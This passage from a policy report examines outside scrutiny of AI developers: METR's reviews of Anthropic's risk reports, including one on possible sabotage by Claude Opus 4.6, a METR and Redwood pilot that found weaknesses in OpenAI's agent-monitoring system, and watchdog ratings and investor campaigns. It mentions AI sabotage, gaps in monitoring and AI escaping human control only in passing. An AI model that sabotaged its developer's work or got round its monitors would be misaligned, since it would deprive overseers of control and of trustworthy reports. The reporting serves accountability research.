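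METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have mostly produced better disclosure. METR published the first in October 2025 and cautioned that its methods wouldn't be reliable against a developer trying to game the review. Its next review covered a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR (2026) assessed a February version and a revised March version, and said it expected the public report to follow the revised one.

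A review can also be negative. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, broad questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such surveys. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

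METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took some changes into account and reached the same verdict. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic delayed a model because of it. But METR returned to the subject in October with employee-like access and gathered its own evidence, which is a better way to answer the question than criticising the company's survey.

The Hugging Face investigation was also an important disclosure, because the public would otherwise have depended on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood had planned two days at the company but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information and suggested edits to the report's structure, emphasis and tone, some of which the researchers accepted. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else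 important to their conclusions.

If METR and Redwood had kept to the original two days, they would have written the report without those transcripts. An evaluator with a fixed contract and list of documents might not have got them. OpenAI benefited too, because it could cite an independent report when California accused it of withholding information.

The summer pilot at OpenAI came closest to producing a verified change in safety practices. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

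If the fixes work, they improved safeguards rather than paperwork, apparently as a direct result of letting evaluators in. Confirming that they work should take fairly little effort, because METR already knows what the weaknesses were and could test them again. It could do this during another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI has provisionally agreed to.

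## Public watchdogs without shares or access

METR can retest OpenAI's monitoring because OpenAI gives it access. A public watchdog has to rely on what companies publish, what their staff disclose and what anyone can observe their models doing. But it can criticize companies harshly because it has no access or fees to lose.

A watchdog can affect a company only through other people who have some leverage over it. Regulators can investigate a broken promise, investors can ask about it before they invest, journalists can publicise it, and employees can complain about it at work. Few of them have time to read every safety policy a developer publishes, so a watchdog reads the policies for them.

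The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, compares what AI companies do with what they promised. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. Because SB 53 makes such frameworks binding, it was also alleging that OpenAI had broken California law. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute was partly about one ambiguous passage, and such ambiguity is common in promises that companies write for themselves.

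### The AI Safety Index

Other watchdogs rank the developers. The best-known ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, including four from China and Europe that this report doesn't discuss, but leaves out Amazon and Microsoft.

The institute gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and an optional company survey. Seven unpaid outside experts then give letter grades, with short reasons and recommendations. The grades are converted to the American school scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is zero.

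| Domain (indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
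| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. If the six domains count equally and all seven experts graded each one, a single expert could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by raising its grade in one domain by a full letter. The gap between Google and xAI is far too large for one such change to close.

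The overall grade also mixes very different subjects, since the reviewers marked companies down for working with armed forces as well as for weak plans to control advanced AI. For an investor who cares mostly about catastrophes, the existential safety row is more relevant, and the best grade there is a D+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes a related point for business customers, that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

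The institute says it wants to create reputational pressure, and a league table suits journalists. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades and a more important finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic's retreat was already well known, but the comparison showed that its main competitors had retreated too.

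Some evidence from other industries suggests that ratings change behaviour. The business researchers Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred companies that a social rating agency had graded on environmental performance. Companies with poor grades later improved more than the others, especially where improvement cost little. This fits the bargaining condition, and suggests that a bad grade is more likely to get an AI developer to publish a missing document than to delay a model.

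### Grading the promises themselves

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI graded only the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They based their 65 criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. One criterion is whether a company states the most harm it is willing to risk, perhaps as a number of deaths.

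Each framework gets a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it never mentions the criterion, 25% if it partly addresses it with few details, and 75% if it addresses it well with minor gaps. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored the group on governance, and two more checked the results. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can identify exactly where it disagrees.

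The overall score is the average of the four groups. These are the results for the seven developers in this report, with xAI standing for SpaceX:

| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
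| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |

Stelling and colleagues accept that nuclear power had decades to work out its rules, which a developer could fairly point out. They also calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion from its competitors. At least one AI company has already put each of those commitments in writing, so it is hard for the others to call them impossible.

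Meta scores slightly above Google in Stelling and colleagues' ranking, though it is well behind Google in the AI Safety Index. The index gives credit for things such as published research, while Stelling and colleagues count only what a company's framework commits it to do. Google's framework is full of phrases like "if deemed necessary". Neither ranking is wrong, but anyone quoting one should know what it measures.

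Scores for documents also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score of 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which included the pledge to pause that the company has since abandoned.

### Whether ratings reward paperwork

A company can raise its score in SaferAI's study through better writing alone. The index is less exposed to this problem, but 10 of its 37 indicators concern sharing information, the area where Anthropic gets its best grade.

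Stelling and colleagues concede most of this. A company may take precautions that it doesn't publish, or publish promises that it doesn't keep. It may also keep a promise badly, for instance by setting the threshold for a dangerous capability so high that no model reaches it in time, or by hiring an auditor who doesn't know enough. Public documents aren't enough to distinguish these cases, and the raters say that independent audits are needed. They also admit that public ratings could tempt companies to make impressive promises for the sake of their reputation.

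They reply that the practices they look for are ones a company should describe publicly, so that others can judge them before anything goes wrong. A low-scoring framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. A low score is much stronger evidence of poor accountability than a high score is of safety, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never made.

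Laws like SB 53 can turn a promise written to please a rater into a legal obligation. They also give a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording such as "we may consider pausing", which is very hard to violate. A rater who marks down vague wording gives the developer a reason to be specific, which is useful even if the rater never learns what happens inside the company.

### The deadline xAI missed

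xAI provides a fairly well-documented case of a developer acting after a watchdog caught it missing a commitment. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said a revised version would follow within three months. In May The Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed with no new version, and the technology press picked up the story.

In July, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the developer's description of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to share such results. In August, it published the final framework and a card for Grok 4.

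This improved disclosure, but the final policy was weaker than the draft in one respect. Stelling and colleagues note that it left out the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They add that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. If The Midas Project had counted only whether xAI eventually published a framework, it would have recorded a success and missed the removal of the thresholds.

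The Midas Project may not have caused the publication either. In July, researchers at rival companies criticised xAI's missing model card, and at the end of the month xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework. The Midas Project's complaint came first, but xAI published three months after it and only a few weeks after the July events.

### Guidelight's letter to SpaceX investors

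Watchdogs can also address investors directly, ideally when a company is asking them for money. On 19 May 2026 the watchdog Guidelight wrote to prospective SpaceX investors about xAI, which SpaceX had bought in February. SpaceX filed its public prospectus the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Requires a Leap of Faith in AI, Musk and Mars* (2026).

That prospectus did warn investors about xAI's chatbot, Grok. Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reports that SpaceX said Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could bring regulatory and reputational trouble. But SpaceX is very unlikely to have rewritten the prospectus overnight. In April, Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters had seen a draft in which SpaceX already warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images.

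SpaceX had a better opportunity to respond when it amended the filing around the start of June. *SpaceX IPO Filing Warns of Equity Dilution and Data Center Water Risks* (2026), by the cryptocurrency firm Cobo, describes two additions, neither of them about making Grok safer. The first is about issuing more shares in future deals, and the second is about finding enough water to cool data centres. Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing*, took the first as a possible sign of a huge merger.

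Cobo also reports that SpaceX cut its target valuation from at least $2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. This is weak evidence that the letter had an effect, because the cut mostly returned the figure to the $1.75 trillion that Satter and colleagues had reported as the expected valuation in April. SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, the amount the press had expected before the letter.

Four days later another group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing hadn't mentioned the departure of xAI co-founders after the takeover, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The complaint was precise and went to a regulator that can act on omissions, but SpaceX had already raised the money. Guidelight's letter came early enough that some investors may have read it and stayed away, but there is no sign that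 it changed the price, the terms or the disclosures.

### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, waited even longer, publishing its "MisAnthropic" statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also said the company had undercut its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suited it.

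At least 80 people signed the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included Oliver Hart, the economist whose theory of shareholder voting appears earlier, as well as campaigners for slower AI development and entrepreneurs who want it to speed up. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement made no concrete request to investors. One signatory, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, however, urged them to think twice before buying.

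Tegmark's institute had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. The two positions are compatible, since the best of a group of poor performers can still be unsafe, but Anthropic can quote the ranking without mentioning its C+ grade.

The charge about lobbying is harder to assess. The center says Anthropic resisted several state bills, including California's SB 1047 in 2024. Exame notes that Anthropic proposed changes to that bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it. Exame also notes that Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 a year later. The center answers that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet.

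Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September the company had responded to a researcher who had resigned over safety by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe.

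Amodei also told CNBC that Anthropic was like a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now go 200, and had chosen 90, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). By that comparison, the company is still going 50% faster than before, which is roughly what the signatories objected to.

The statement did not deter investors. The offering stayed on schedule, and on the day of the statement the press expected a price of $83 a share, above the prospectus range. Mint put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion in the offering, and by the end of the first day it was $1.75 trillion. Any effect on the share price must have been small, though nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the statement.

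The date alone might explain this, because most buyers in an offering have already decided by the day before trading. The statement also contained little new information for them, since Anthropic had publicly dropped its pause pledge nine months earlier. Tegmark complained that Anthropic boasts to investors about self-improving AI as a competitive advantage, but someone who cares only about profit could take that as a reason to buy. A campaign like this has a better chance with employees and legislators, who have reasons besides profit to care.

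### Which pressure worked

When a developer changes its practices, several groups can usually claim credit. Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators four days after the researcher resigned in September, and the Los Angeles Times describes his essay as a response to the resignation. But researchers had been asking for deeper access for years, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Any one of these may have been enough to prompt the promise, or it may have taken all three.

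Some evidence of influence is stronger than a matching date. If a developer adopts an unusual measure that only one watchdog had proposed, the watchdog probably influenced the decision. Drafts can also help, as the April version of SpaceX's prospectus did by ruling out one explanation. Interviews with the people who made the decision would be better still, though they may prefer to say they had already planned it.

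Ratings offer another test. If companies improve on the items in an index but not on equally cheap precautions that it leaves out, the index is a likely cause, because a new law or a general increase in concern about safety should have affected both. But this result would also support the objection about paperwork, since it would mean that companies were trying to raise their scores. With only nine companies in the index, even a clear pattern could be due to chance.

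### Who pays the watchdogs

Watchdogs depend on donors rather than developers' fees, and some donors have money in AI. The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is one of its founders. Musk's company now gets an F and Anthropic ranks first, so funding alone doesn't explain the grades. The institute also runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and low grades support its argument that voluntary promises aren't working.

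One of the index's seven reviewers runs the advocacy group Encode. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, reports that a fund associated with Tallinn recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025. SaferAI discloses a more direct conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%.

The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The center's statement therefore went against a major funder's financial interest. But its director, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to Anthropic's competitor xAI in 2023 for a nominal salary, and an xAI co-founder signed the statement.

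In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics, including The Midas Project, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, partly to find out whether he was funding them. The Midas Project said he wasn't. A small nonprofit has to spend time and money on lawyers to respond to a subpoena, whatever the answer is.

Fear of losing money may keep watchdogs quiet more than it shapes what they say. Exame reports that Hendrycks told Gizmodo some organisations privately agreed with the statement but wouldn't sign it because they feared for their relationships or funding. He had an obvious reason to suggest that support went beyond the signatories. But many AI safety groups rely on a few donors, and Anthropic's listing has made some of those donors much richer.
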